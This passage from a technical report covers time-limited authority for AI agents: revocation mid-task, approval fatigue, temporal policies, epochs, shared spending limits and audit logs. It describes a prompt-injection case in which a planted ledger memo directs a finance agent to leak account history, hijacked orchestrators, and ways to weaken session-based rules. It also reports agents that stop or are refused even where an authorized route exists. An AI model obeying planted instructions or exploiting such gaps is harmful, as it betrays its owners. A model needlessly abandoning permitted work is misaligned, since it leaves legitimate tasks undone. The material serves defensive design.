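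*r* / (*n* × *o*)

If a recheck takes 20 milliseconds and an operation takes 10, rechecking adds 4% to operation time with a budget of 50 operations, 20% with a budget of 10, and 200% with a check at every operation. The agent can avoid some of this delay by requesting its next budget before the current one runs out, but the answer is then slightly older when the agent starts to rely on it.

### When authority ends halfway through a task

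Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and a manager withdraws its permission after 600. A check that stops the next operation keeps the agent from moving the remaining 400, but it leaves the company's records split between the two databases.

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the other 400 | A half-finished job is more dangerous than a finished one, and the original grant allowed for this | Whatever led the manager to withdraw permission continues |
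| Pause | The permission is likely to return soon | Staff edit records in both databases during the pause |
| Undo the first 600 | Every step is reversible | Other programs may already rely on the moved records |
| Return a partial result | The work is reading or analysis | The recipient takes the result as complete |

What an agent should do when its authority ends depends on why it ended. If the permission expired, the agent can pause and ask for another. If the manager suspects that an attacker has hijacked the agent, the agent should do nothing more, not even clean-up, because the attacker would control that too.

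Undoing the work is also difficult because deleting 600 records from the new database requires permission, which the manager has just withdrawn. A company can plan for this by giving a separate program permission to clean up only the records that the job has moved. Some steps, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

A partial result may also contain material its recipient is no longer allowed to see. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* notes that revoking a credential does not remove what an agent has already read. When the analyst in Tallam's takeover example loses access to some documents, a summary marked as incomplete is acceptable only if the agent leaves out what it read in those documents.

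Designers can avoid many of these choices by deciding where a task may stop. In the record-moving job, the software could copy ten records, confirm the copies and delete the originals as one atomic group, with an access check in each group. Withdrawing access would then never leave a record half moved, and at most one group could still finish after the withdrawal. An additional check between the copy and the deletion would make things worse, because a refusal there would leave duplicates.

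The owner also needs to know how far an interrupted action got. Wang recommends that an operator's screen distinguish between work that is waiting for authority, work that has permission but an unknown outcome, and work that the gate has rejected. An operator who restarts permitted work without checking whether it already went through might repeat a payment.

### Finding another way after a refusal

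Sometimes an agent can regain authority and complete its task. Santos-Grueiro's study of 18 service tasks included 108 runs per model in which circumstances changed and the service made its own final check. In 66 of these runs, the agent should have stopped because the owner had withdrawn approval or closed the agent's route without replacing it. In the other 42, the agent could still succeed by rereading a changed fact, waiting for an earlier step to finish or correcting the request's target.

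| Model | Found an authorized way forward |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 of 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 of 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 of 42 |

Fable recovered in every case that it answered; Anthropic's interface refused the other 13. Sonnet's result is more surprising, because it never made an unauthorized change after an announcement in the unprotected runs. It was good at stopping but worse at finding out what it could still do. A company that counts only unauthorized changes would miss this weakness and the unfinished work it causes.

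Recovery was better in the LangChain tests. In 20 runs, the four models other than Qwen reread the ticket after a refusal, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones. Agents can also waste effort when they compete. When sixteen workers held reservations for the same ticket, only one write in sixteen succeeded, even with ten-second reservations. The first write changed the ticket's version, so longer reservations would not have helped the other fifteen workers.

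Mistaken refusals add up over a long task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions and blocks risky ones. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If each mistake ended the task and the mistakes were independent, a task of 200 harmless calls would fail about 55% of the time. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it refers the decision to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

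Retry limits also matter for time-based rules because an agent whose permission has expired may repeat the same request indefinitely. A refusal should therefore state whether the agent can renew the permission, has to wait or must stop.

### Approving by habit

Most people who use coding agents have seen requests for their approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent was no longer faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

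Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reading the code afterwards does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

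Both surveys rely on self-reports, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports what users did. They approved 97% of permission requests, which alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Each tester saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

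The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same at the start.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. The alternative, according to the study, was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that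 let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

A short expiry time on a human approval can lead to a permission that never expires. Suppose a company makes an engineer renew an agent's access every 15 minutes, or 32 times in an eight-hour day. If the engineer chooses "don't ask again" on the second day, the agent will still have access after the task and the project end, and perhaps after the engineer leaves the company.

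Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action, which took 142 seconds on average. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the first group.

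The main reason was that people rarely used the rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions they were asked about but hadn't requested. The two groups differed in more than the number of approval requests, so the experiment does not show that fewer requests caused the extra approvals.

People may review a whole plan more carefully than a single action. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its requests for single actions, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Another way to reduce the demand on users' attention is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs something outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut requests by 84%, but warns that it works only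 if the sandbox is configured correctly.

An automatic reviewer doesn't tire, but it can misjudge whether a user's earlier consent covers the current action, which is a central question in time-based control. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier statement by the user as consent. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

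Much of the burden disappears if the system separates checking an approval from asking for one. When the online shop's engineer approves a release at six, the deployment service can look up that approval as often as necessary without interrupting anyone. It needs to ask the engineer again only if the approval has expired or a fact it was based on has changed.

### When the policy service is unreachable

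More frequent checks, like shorter token lifetimes, make agents depend more on a central service. If that service is down, the enforcement point must either refuse requests (failing closed) or allow them without a current answer (failing open).

For the shop's release, allowing the request when the policy service is down does more harm than refusing it. Suppose the service fails at 01:30, after the engineer has withdrawn approval. Refusing the request leaves the shop on its old version until morning, while allowing it gives customers the faulty one. An attacker who knows that the system fails open can also block the policy service to gain whatever access the checks would have denied.

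Suppose a hospital uses an agent to pass urgent alarms from patients' monitors to the doctor on call. If the policy service is down and the gateway refuses the message, a patient may go without treatment. If the gateway allows a message that it should have refused, a doctor gets an unnecessary call or sees a patient's name without current permission. Refusing is worse here, provided the gateway allows unchecked messages only if they are alarms sent to doctors on a fixed list.

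Let *p* be the chance that the agent has lost its authority since the last answer, *A* the harm of allowing an unauthorized action, and *R* the harm of refusing an authorized one. Allowing the request does less expected harm when

*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *R*

Suppose the chance of withdrawal, *p*, is 1%, a faulty release would cost $200,000 and a delay would cost $500. Allowing the release then has an expected cost of $2,000, compared with $495 for refusing it. The estimate of *p* should be higher if an attacker could have caused the outage.

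An intermediate option is for an enforcement point to keep using its last answer for a few minutes or a few operations. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, the issuer processes waiting revocations from a saved log when it recovers, which it should do before renewing anyone's access. The rule-checking program in Yan's study refers requests to a person when its classifier fails. This is sensible for an occasional fault, but a long outage would send every request to the same tired reviewer.

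Published designs mostly favour refusal. Wang recommends refusal or a new review when the system cannot establish the facts, and Santos-Grueiro's design may also abandon a change if evidence is unavailable. Neither paper measured how much legitimate work a real outage would stop.

### How often to check a given action

Some systems already vary how often they check according to risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. By default, they must ask before changing files elsewhere or submitting a computation.

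For repeated actions, an organisation can estimate the best interval. Suppose a system checks every *T* hours and each check costs *c*, including the cost of any work it stops by mistake. Owners withdraw authority *w* times an hour on average, the agent makes *v* operations an hour, and each unauthorized operation does harm *h*. A withdrawal falls halfway between two checks on average, so the total cost per hour is

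*c* / *T* + *w* × *v* × *h* × *T* / 2

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (*w* × *v* × *h*))

Suppose an agent updates one customer record a second, and its owner withdraws its authority once every 100 days. Each update made after a withdrawal costs 50 cents to repair. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent, checking about every three minutes gives the lowest total cost of checks and repairs. If each check instead takes a minute of someone's time, worth one dollar, the best interval is about an hour and 40 minutes.

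The formula doesn't suit a single action with a large effect, such as the shop's release, where one check made as part of the change is more useful than any number of earlier checks. The formula also assumes that each check works equally well, which is reasonable for a database lookup but not for a person who has already answered 50 requests.

Companies could measure most of these quantities from their own logs, including how often owners withdraw authority while work is under way. The missing quantity is how reviewers' accuracy changes as requests become more frequent. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign people to receive frequent or infrequent approval requests on their own projects, give both groups the same number of dangerous or outdated actions, and compare how much harm gets through and how much legitimate work is lost in each group.

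## What a valid time window does not prevent

A system that rechecks an agent's authority at every operation can still allow an attack made while that authority is valid. Designers disagree about how much a time limit can achieve. Black presents time as a security boundary in its own right, while in Santos-Grueiro's commit-time rule a current approval is only one of several conditions a change must meet.

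### Harm done while the permission is fresh

Hostile text can mislead an agent while its permission is still valid. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, gives the example of a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night, using a permission that lasts ten minutes. An attacker has planted an instruction in a ledger memo, telling the agent to send the full account history to the processor's support desk. The agent reads the memo within the ten minutes, while doing its permitted task, so an expiry check would pass. A fresh check of the owner's approval would also pass, because the owner hasn't withdrawn it. Ten minutes is also plenty of time for the theft. The attacker who stole Cloudflare's support cases through Drift copied them in just over three minutes.

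A small operation budget offers little protection here, because the attacker can use it for the most harmful operations, and sending the account history may take only one. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access to a data source stops future reads but not the use of information that the workflow has already stored. If the finance agent keeps notes between runs, account details from Monday may still be there on Friday, long after Monday's permission expired. Changing permissions also can't recall information that the agent has already sent to someone.

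A time limit reduces exposure but isn't meant to judge an agent's purpose. How much it reduces exposure depends on whether the attack requires the agent to be working. Suppose a thief copies the finance agent's credential and tries it at a random moment. A permanent credential would always work, but one valid for ten minutes a day would work with a probability of 10 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.7%. The limit doesn't protect against the memo, because the agent reads it while working, which is always inside the window.

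An enforced time limit is still a security boundary, but it restricts only when the agent acts, not where it sends data or how much several agents do in total. Treating time as one condition among several therefore fits these cases better, and is compatible with Black's own description of time as "part of the trust decision."

### Rules about what happened earlier

Some harmful actions look harmless until they are compared with what the agent did before. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced rules that make this comparison for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS calls them temporal policies, where "temporal" refers to the sequence of events, as in "no sale without an earlier approval." The product documentation, *Temporal policies*, distinguishes them from time-based conditions, which depend on the clock, such as "no deployments before 02:00." Elapsed time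 still matters in a temporal policy, because each condition checks events over a set preceding period of up to 24 hours.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* defines a trajectory as the ordered sequence of an agent's actions in a session. Each action can add up to three kinds of event to the trajectory, according to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. A request event contains the action's inputs. If the tool succeeds, a response event adds its outputs. An error event shows that a policy refused the request or that the tool failed. Each event also identifies the requester and the session.

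The policy engine runs at a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code. When a call arrives, the engine looks up the relevant events, evaluates the rules, and allows or refuses it.

One of AWS's example rules allows an agent to sell shares only after a matching approval. A request to sell *n* shares of stock *s* at time *t* passes if the record contains a positive approval for exactly *n* shares of *s* at some time *t*′, where

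*t* − 1 hour ≤ *t*′ ≤ *t*

The table applies the rule to an approval for 100 shares of one company.

| Approval in the record | The agent asks to sell | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 shares | Refuse |
| 20 minutes ago | 100 shares | Allow |
| 20 minutes ago | 200 shares | Refuse |
| 70 minutes ago | 100 shares | Refuse |
| 20 minutes ago, and the agent has already sold 100 shares | Another 100 shares | Allow |

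The last row is probably not what the approver intended. Another pattern in AWS's documentation limits an approval to one use by requiring that no sale has been completed since the approval. An agent could still use the approval twice by sending two requests at once, because neither sale has been completed when the engine checks the other.

The record also shows only that an approval occurred, not that it still stands. If the approver cancels the approval ten minutes later in a separate system, the gateway has no record of the cancellation and allows the sale. A rule can require that no cancellation has followed the approval, but this works only if cancellations are recorded as events in the same session.

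A caller can also weaken some rules by starting a new session, because the caller chooses the session's identifier and each new session starts with an empty history. A limit on the number of transfers starts again from zero, and a rule that forbids an action after some earlier event no longer takes that event into account. A rule that requires an earlier approval becomes stricter, because the agent has to obtain approval again. AWS warns that a session limit is not a security control against a determined caller. A company that wanted to rely on one would need a component outside the agent's control to assign the identifiers.

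Rules about sequence are also easy to get wrong. AWS's article describes a banking agent that needs an up-to-date market price for every trade and an adviser's approval for trades above $25,000. In the copy on HKU SPACE's AI Hub, these requirements appear as separate permissions. Under AWS's documented rules, one matching permission is enough unless another rule forbids the action, so an agent with a fresh price could make a $30,000 trade that nobody had approved. Another rule in that copy is meant to stop trades after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but it permits trades only when there has been no such contact. To enforce all the requirements, the bank would have to combine them in one permission or forbid any trade that fails one of them.

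### When history can only remove permissions

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model also bases decisions on what a task has already done, but the history can only reduce what the agent may do next. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. In the finance example, it works as follows:

1. The harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, fetches the processor's report. Policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness does not yet pass it to the agent.
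2. The system removes the agent's permission to contact the processor or its support desk. The agent may still read the two ledgers and send one summary to the finance team.
3. Every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new restrictions. If any confirmation is missing, the harness keeps holding the report.
4. The harness releases the report, and the agent continues its work.

When the agent reads the planted memo and tries to contact the support desk, the harness blocks the attempt. The network separately blocks any direct connection. The attacker can't leak the account history through the summary either, because the summary has a fixed format with a few numbers and no free text.

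In AgentCore, an earlier event can allow or block a later action. A rule might block the agent from sending outside email after it reads a confidential file, but only until the read falls outside the rule's look-back period. Under Cloudflare's model, the restriction lasts until the task ends, even if the agent's credential is renewed. A later task that receives the protected data normally starts with the same restrictions. This partly addresses the risk from information the agent retains, provided the system has classified that information correctly and checks any memory carried over from earlier tasks.

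Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak through a compromised destination that policy allows, a summary format that permits too much, or a route outside the controls. The model also leaves open what to do when one agent serves several people. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read the figures for Alice could reveal them when answering Bob. Keeping a separate context for each person prevents this but removes much of the benefit of a shared agent.

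### Evidence from outside the two companies

AWS and Cloudflare describe their own designs and support them with worked examples rather than measured results. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS built its rule language on metric first-order temporal logic, a formal way to state requirements about the order, timing and data of past events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence about the general approach. It applied the same logic to recorded agent runs, but did not use AWS's product or run any agents.

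One test used five general rules, such as one that requires approval before any deletion. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attack chains in one collection and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in another, but they also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs in the second collection. On banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, since legitimate banking also involves moving money. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the rules mostly identified risky types of action. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well such rules would work with a complete history.

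A complete history also has to be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checked where a value, such as a payee's account, had come from. A single planted line of text defeated a simple version of the check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the lookup that produced it stopped the attack without reducing detection. One of AWS's example rules similarly allows a transfer only to an account that appears in the recorded output of an earlier lookup.

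Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tether*, a study from Google DeepMind and three other institutions, that rules over past events keep no lasting labels on files, so a policy has to reconstruct where data went over a fixed number of steps. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory.

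Tether labels the inventory as sensitive and copies the label to any file that receives its contents. It can then block the second upload but still let the agent upload an unrelated public file. A ratchet that removed all outside destinations after the agent accessed the inventory would stop both uploads. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it was designed to cover and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. These results also come from Tether's designers, and they exclude attacks that Tether couldn't trace or that broke no rule about data flow.

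### Two agents buying one item

Even with a perfect history of each agent's actions, a system can fail to enforce a limit that several agents share. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user wants one item, and the agent in charge delegates the purchase to two others, each permitted to buy one. If each finds a seller, the user ends up with two items. Both permissions are current, neither agent exceeds its own limit, and a fresh check of either permission would pass.

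If *m* agents may each buy *q* items, together they may buy *m* × *q* items. Making the permissions expire sooner doesn't change that total. The system needs a shared record of how many more items the agents may buy for the whole task, and it must update that record before an agent places an order.

Both agents could read "one available" before either places an order. The service that keeps the record therefore has to check that at least *q* items remain and reserve *q* of them in one atomic step.

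| Event | Available | Reserved | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task begins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A asks to reserve one, and the service agrees | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B asks to reserve one, and the service refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The seller confirms A's order | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three numbers always add up to the task's limit. The order in which the agents ask affects only which one buys the item. Every route to a seller has to require a reservation.

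Limits on money also need to count transfers when they are requested. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has finished when the others arrive. Adding up requests instead would make it refuse the third.

Each request then acts somewhat like a reservation, but the record of requests is a poor substitute for a shared balance. A failed transfer still counts towards the total until it falls outside the look-back period. Successful transfers also stop counting then, so a task that runs for several days could exceed its overall limit. In AgentCore, agents that act for different users have separate histories, even if they present the same session identifier.

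A reservation is hardest to manage when nobody knows whether the purchase went through, such as when agent A sends an order and the connection fails before the seller replies. If the reservation expires after ten minutes, agent B can reserve the item and buy a second one. The expiry would then allow more purchases than the user wanted, unless the seller also refuses to process A's order after the deadline.

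Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the order's approval on record, with its outcome marked as unknown, until the seller can say what happened. A nonce lets the seller reject an exact repeat of the order, but it doesn't help if an agent changes the order or tries another seller. A shared reservation still prevents a second purchase in those cases, because A's unresolved order has used up the task's limit and the service will refuse to reserve another item. The drawback is that if the first order did fail, the user may have to wait for the seller to confirm this before an agent can try again.

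## A worked design for a multi-agent system

Expiry times, fresh approval checks, task endings and shared limits prevent different failures, so a company usually needs several of them, each placed in a component that can enforce it. Suppose the online shop hands its evening release to four agents. An orchestrator plans and delegates the work. A coding agent builds the new version, a testing agent tests it, and a deployment agent asks the deployment service to switch customers to it. The shop allows releases only between 22:00 and 00:00 UTC, when an engineer is on duty and few customers are buying.

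The settings below are illustrative. A company should base its own on how long its tests, queues and approvals take.

| Time condition | Illustrative setting | Where the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Release window | From 22:00 until just before 00:00 UTC | Deployment service |
| Agents' credentials | 60 minutes, ending no later than the orchestrator's at 00:00 | Gateway, on every call |
| Permission for one release | 15 minutes, one use | Deployment service |
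| Task state | Approved and tested | Policy decision point, then the deployment service |
| Authority epoch | Rises when someone declares or lifts a freeze | Deployment service |

The deployment service keeps the approval, the task state and the epoch in its own database, so it can check all three one last time under one lock. If another service kept the approval, the shop would need a single-use reservation instead.

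### The policy

The first half of the policy runs when the deployment agent asks for permission, and the second half runs when the command reaches the deployment service.

```
ISSUE (policy decision point)
  record.epoch  = current_epoch            # read this first
  require release.approved and release.state == "tested"
  require no freeze and no security restriction on this release
  record.digest = hash(action, package, target, environment)
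  record.start  = later of (now, 22:00)
  record.end    = earliest of (now + 15 min, credential.end, 24:00)
  record.nonce  = new random identifier
  sign and return record

COMMIT (deployment service, holding a lock on the release's data)
  require a valid signature on record
  if record.nonce in used_nonces: return the saved result
  require 22:00 <= service_clock < 24:00
  require record.start <= service_clock < record.end
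  require release.approved and release.state == "tested"
  require record.epoch == current_epoch
  require record.digest == hash(command as received)
  switch customers over, save the result, add record.nonce to used_nonces
```

The policy decision point must read the epoch before it checks for a freeze. Otherwise, a manager could declare a freeze between the two steps, and the record would carry the new epoch even though the check had found no freeze. The deployment service would then accept the record.

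The record expires no later than the agent's credential, so the worker program that takes the job from the queue can present the record alone, and no reusable credential has to be stored in the queue. The policy writes the end of the window as 24:00 because no time of day is both after 22:00 and before 00:00, so a program that compared times of day with 00:00 would never open the window.

### One evening's release

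| Time | Event | Check that decides | Without that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:50 | The engineer approves the package, provided it passes its tests | The window keeps the approval from taking effect before 22:00 | A tested package could go out while customers are still busy |
| 22:05 | The orchestrator delegates testing and deployment until 23:05 | The gateway limits each agent to its own part of the job | The deployment agent could do anything the orchestrator can |
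| 22:35 | The tests pass, and the deployment agent obtains a record under epoch 7 and queues the job | Task state | An untested package could join the queue |
| 22:41 | A manager declares a freeze because payments are failing | The policy decision point refuses new records, and the epoch rises to 8 | New requests would continue, and the queued job would stay valid until 22:50 |
| 22:42 | The queued job reaches the deployment service | Epoch 7 does not match epoch 8, so the service refuses | The new version would go live one minute into the freeze |
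| 00:01 | The worker retries a later attempt | The window has closed, so the service refuses | The record's own expiry would stop this retry but might not stop one at 00:00:30 |

At 22:42 every other check would have passed, because the window was open, the record had eight minutes left, the package was the approved one, and the nonce was unused.

A "frozen" flag in the deployment service would also have stopped the job at 22:42. But if the manager had lifted the freeze at 22:46, a job still in the queue could have gone ahead under its old record. In the epoch design, lifting the freeze raises the epoch to 9, so the agent must ask again and the policy decision point must recheck the facts.

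In this example, the manager lifts the freeze at 23:40. At 23:52, the deployment agent gets a new record, which ends at midnight instead of lasting the full 15 minutes. The connection fails at 23:58, before the command reaches the deployment service, and the worker tries again at 00:01. A service that allows 60 seconds for clock error could accept a record ending at midnight until just before 00:01, so the deployment service applies no such allowance to the window itself.

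The command at 23:58 might instead have succeeded, with only the reply lost. The retry would then carry a used nonce, and the service would return the saved result. The policy therefore looks up the nonce before it checks the window. If it checked the window first, the service would reject the retry because the window had closed, and the orchestrator might report a failed release when customers already had the new version.

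### What the authorization record contains

The signed record in this policy follows a design by Shajari. It ties permission for one action to the conditions under which the issuer granted it.

| Field | In the record from 22:35 | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, action and target | Deployment agent, deploy, production | Use by another agent or for another purpose |
| Digest of the details | Hash of the package, target and environment | A different package |
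| Validity interval | 22:35 to 22:50 | A command that arrives too late |
| Authority epoch | 7 | A change in what the agent may do |
| Basis version, if needed | 3 | A change that affects this action alone |
| Approval and delegation references | The engineer's approval and the orchestrator's delegation | A withdrawn approval or a broken chain |
| Nonce | A random identifier | A repeated command |

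The enforcement point recomputes the digest from the command it received, as in ZeroGate. If any required value is out of date or does not match, the enforcement point refuses the record. The agent can't update an old record and must repeat the whole authorization.

The epoch tracks changes to an agent's general authority, while the basis version tracks changes to the grounds for a specific action. In Shajari's example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and one $8,000 order also needs clearance from the compliance department. If the department withdraws that clearance, the agent's general limit is still $10,000, so the epoch stays the same. But the basis version rises, so the enforcement point refuses the queued order. The shop's policy provides the same protection by reading the engineer's approval directly while holding the lock.

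Shajari tested part of this design in a trading program with a simulated broker. In the main test, the program authorized an order under epoch 1. The market then moved into conditions that the agent's safety evaluations did not cover, which reduced the agent's authority and raised the epoch to 2. The program's gateway rejected the old order without calling the broker. In a control test, a change to a dashboard's colour theme did not change the epoch, and the order went through. In another test, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost access to live trading. It regained the higher limit and live trading under epoch 3 when the market returned to normal.

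These tests show that the epoch logic works in one program. The prototype did not implement the digest or the basis version, and the test presented the old order directly to the gateway instead of leaving it in a queue. The test also did not cover a change that arrives after the gateway's check but before the broker accepts the order. Comparing two epochs took about 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating the agent's authority took 3.6 microseconds. These timings exclude networks and databases, and they come from a security-operations configuration, not the trading one.

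The epoch changes only after someone or something notices a problem. If the shop's payments had begun to fail at 22:38, the agents would have had three more minutes under epoch 7. The tests do not measure such delays because Shajari supplied the changes to the program directly. Shajari also keeps one epoch for everything an agent may do, so changing one limit invalidates all of the agent's pending actions. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could use this to stop legitimate work repeatedly.

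### When one agent becomes unsafe

A person orders a freeze, but a release can also become unsafe if an attacker hijacks one of the agents. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes a zero-trust model for this case. If an attacker takes over the orchestrator at 22:20, the deployment agent still has a valid credential and a proper delegation, so it would pass a check of those two things.

Khan and Syed distinguish the authority an agent received, *D*, from the authority it can use now, *E*:

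*E* = *D* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*

The symbol ∩ means "only what is in both". *C* is what the current mode of this branch of the work allows, and *K* is what policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and the agents above it. The formula can only remove permissions from *D*, so no security report can give an agent more permissions than it received.

Monitoring software outside the model reports each agent as normal, degraded or compromised. At every request, the policy decision point verifies the agent's identity and delegation chain, checks that the action is within *D*, and works out which agents above the requesting agent in the chain matter for this action. It then reads the latest reports on those agents, applies the restrictions and sends its decision to the enforcement point. If a required report is missing or too old, it refuses the action.

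The table applies Khan and Syed's worked cases to the shop, using a policy that considers the orchestrator's condition for deployments but not for reading deployment status.

| Report | What the deployment agent may do |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Read the status and deploy |
| The orchestrator is degraded | Read the status only |
| The latest report on the orchestrator is too old | Read the status only |
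| The deployment agent has read hostile text | Only what "jail" mode allows, such as reading approved diagnostic files |
| An agent in an unrelated project is compromised | Read the status and deploy |

In the fourth case, the policy also marks the orchestrator's work on this release for reassessment, because that work may depend on what the deployment agent reported. The orchestrator's work on other projects continues.

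The shop should treat the whole release as one branch. An event spreads to agents above and below on the same delegation path, but the testing and deployment agents are on separate paths under the orchestrator. Otherwise, if a hostile file misleads the testing agent into reporting success, the deployment agent could remain unrestricted. The shop should also raise the authority epoch whenever the branch's mode changes, because Khan and Syed's model affects the next request but does not recall a job already in a queue.

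Khan and Syed did not build the system or run any experiments. Their guarantees follow from the formula and from assumptions, including that reports are trustworthy and that no agent can bypass the enforcement point. A false alarm can stop legitimate work, and a missed attack leaves the agents' authority unchanged. Jail mode only narrows what policy permits, so keeping a hijacked program away from files and networks also requires a sandbox. Khan and Syed leave open whether the model does better than an ordinary policy engine that receives the same reports.

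### Matching checks to actions

Most of an agent's actions need fewer checks than a release. Surapani and colleagues suggest three levels: a narrow token and a log entry for low-risk reads, a server check for medium-risk operations, and renewed approval from the owner for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments.

The last level is too broad if it means a fresh prompt each time, because people who see many approval requests stop reading them. An owner could instead approve a list of payments once, provided the approval names each payee and amount. The choice also depends on who controls the system where the action takes effect.

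| Action | Suitable checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | A short-lived credential, a limit on the number of calls, and a log | The agent learns nothing secret and changes nothing, so an outdated permission does little harm |
| Changing internal records | A check of authority and record version inside the database write, plus an operation budget | The company runs the database, so it can check and write in one atomic step, and the budget limits mistakes that the check misses |
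| Paying | Approval of the exact payee and amount, a shared spending limit, an identifier that the bank accepts only once, and a last check before sending | The bank can't see the company's approvals, and the company may be unable to recall an accepted payment |
| Deploying | The window, the approval, the task state, the epoch and the exact package, all under one lock | One command affects every customer, and it may have waited in a queue |

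For payments, a company must say which moment its last check protects. Shajari points out that creating a payment instruction, releasing it to the bank's connector, having the bank accept it and entering it in the accounts are separate events. A check just before release does not cover the time between release and the bank's acceptance.

Reading public data is also no longer low-risk when the agent can act on hostile instructions in the data. The protection should then apply to the later action, such as a payment, rather than to the read.

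### What to log

Suppose the shop's 23:58 command had succeeded and a reviewer asked the next morning why the service allowed it. A log entry with only the agent's name, the time and the word "allowed" would not answer the question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that such a log cannot show whether delegated authority was valid when an agent used it. Janssen holds that the log must also record the delegation, its scope, any revocation and the period in which the authority applied, but that even these are not sufficient, because a record can look complete and still be false. An experiment to test the argument with expert reviewers has no published results yet.

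The log should also record the details of each action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so a reviewer cannot reconstruct what happened. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar gap in a draft IETF standard for agent authorization. The draft's minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email.

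Zhao also explains why the agent's own log is not enough. In a constructed example, a company claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for one email contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery. But the authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no matching grant, so the email contradicts the claim. For another email, the agent's log names no grant and the company has lost an hour of the server's log, so nobody can tell whether the email was authorized. Signatures would not solve this, because they can show that nobody altered an entry but not that every event was logged.

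The shop should therefore collect records from several components, each written by the one that knows the fact.

| Written by | What to record |
|---|---|
| Approval service | Who approved which package, when, on what conditions, and any withdrawal |
| Gateway | Who delegated what to whom, and until when |
| Policy decision point | The full authorization record, the policy version, the facts it read and their ages, and the decision |
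| Freeze and security controls | Every epoch change, its cause and who made it |
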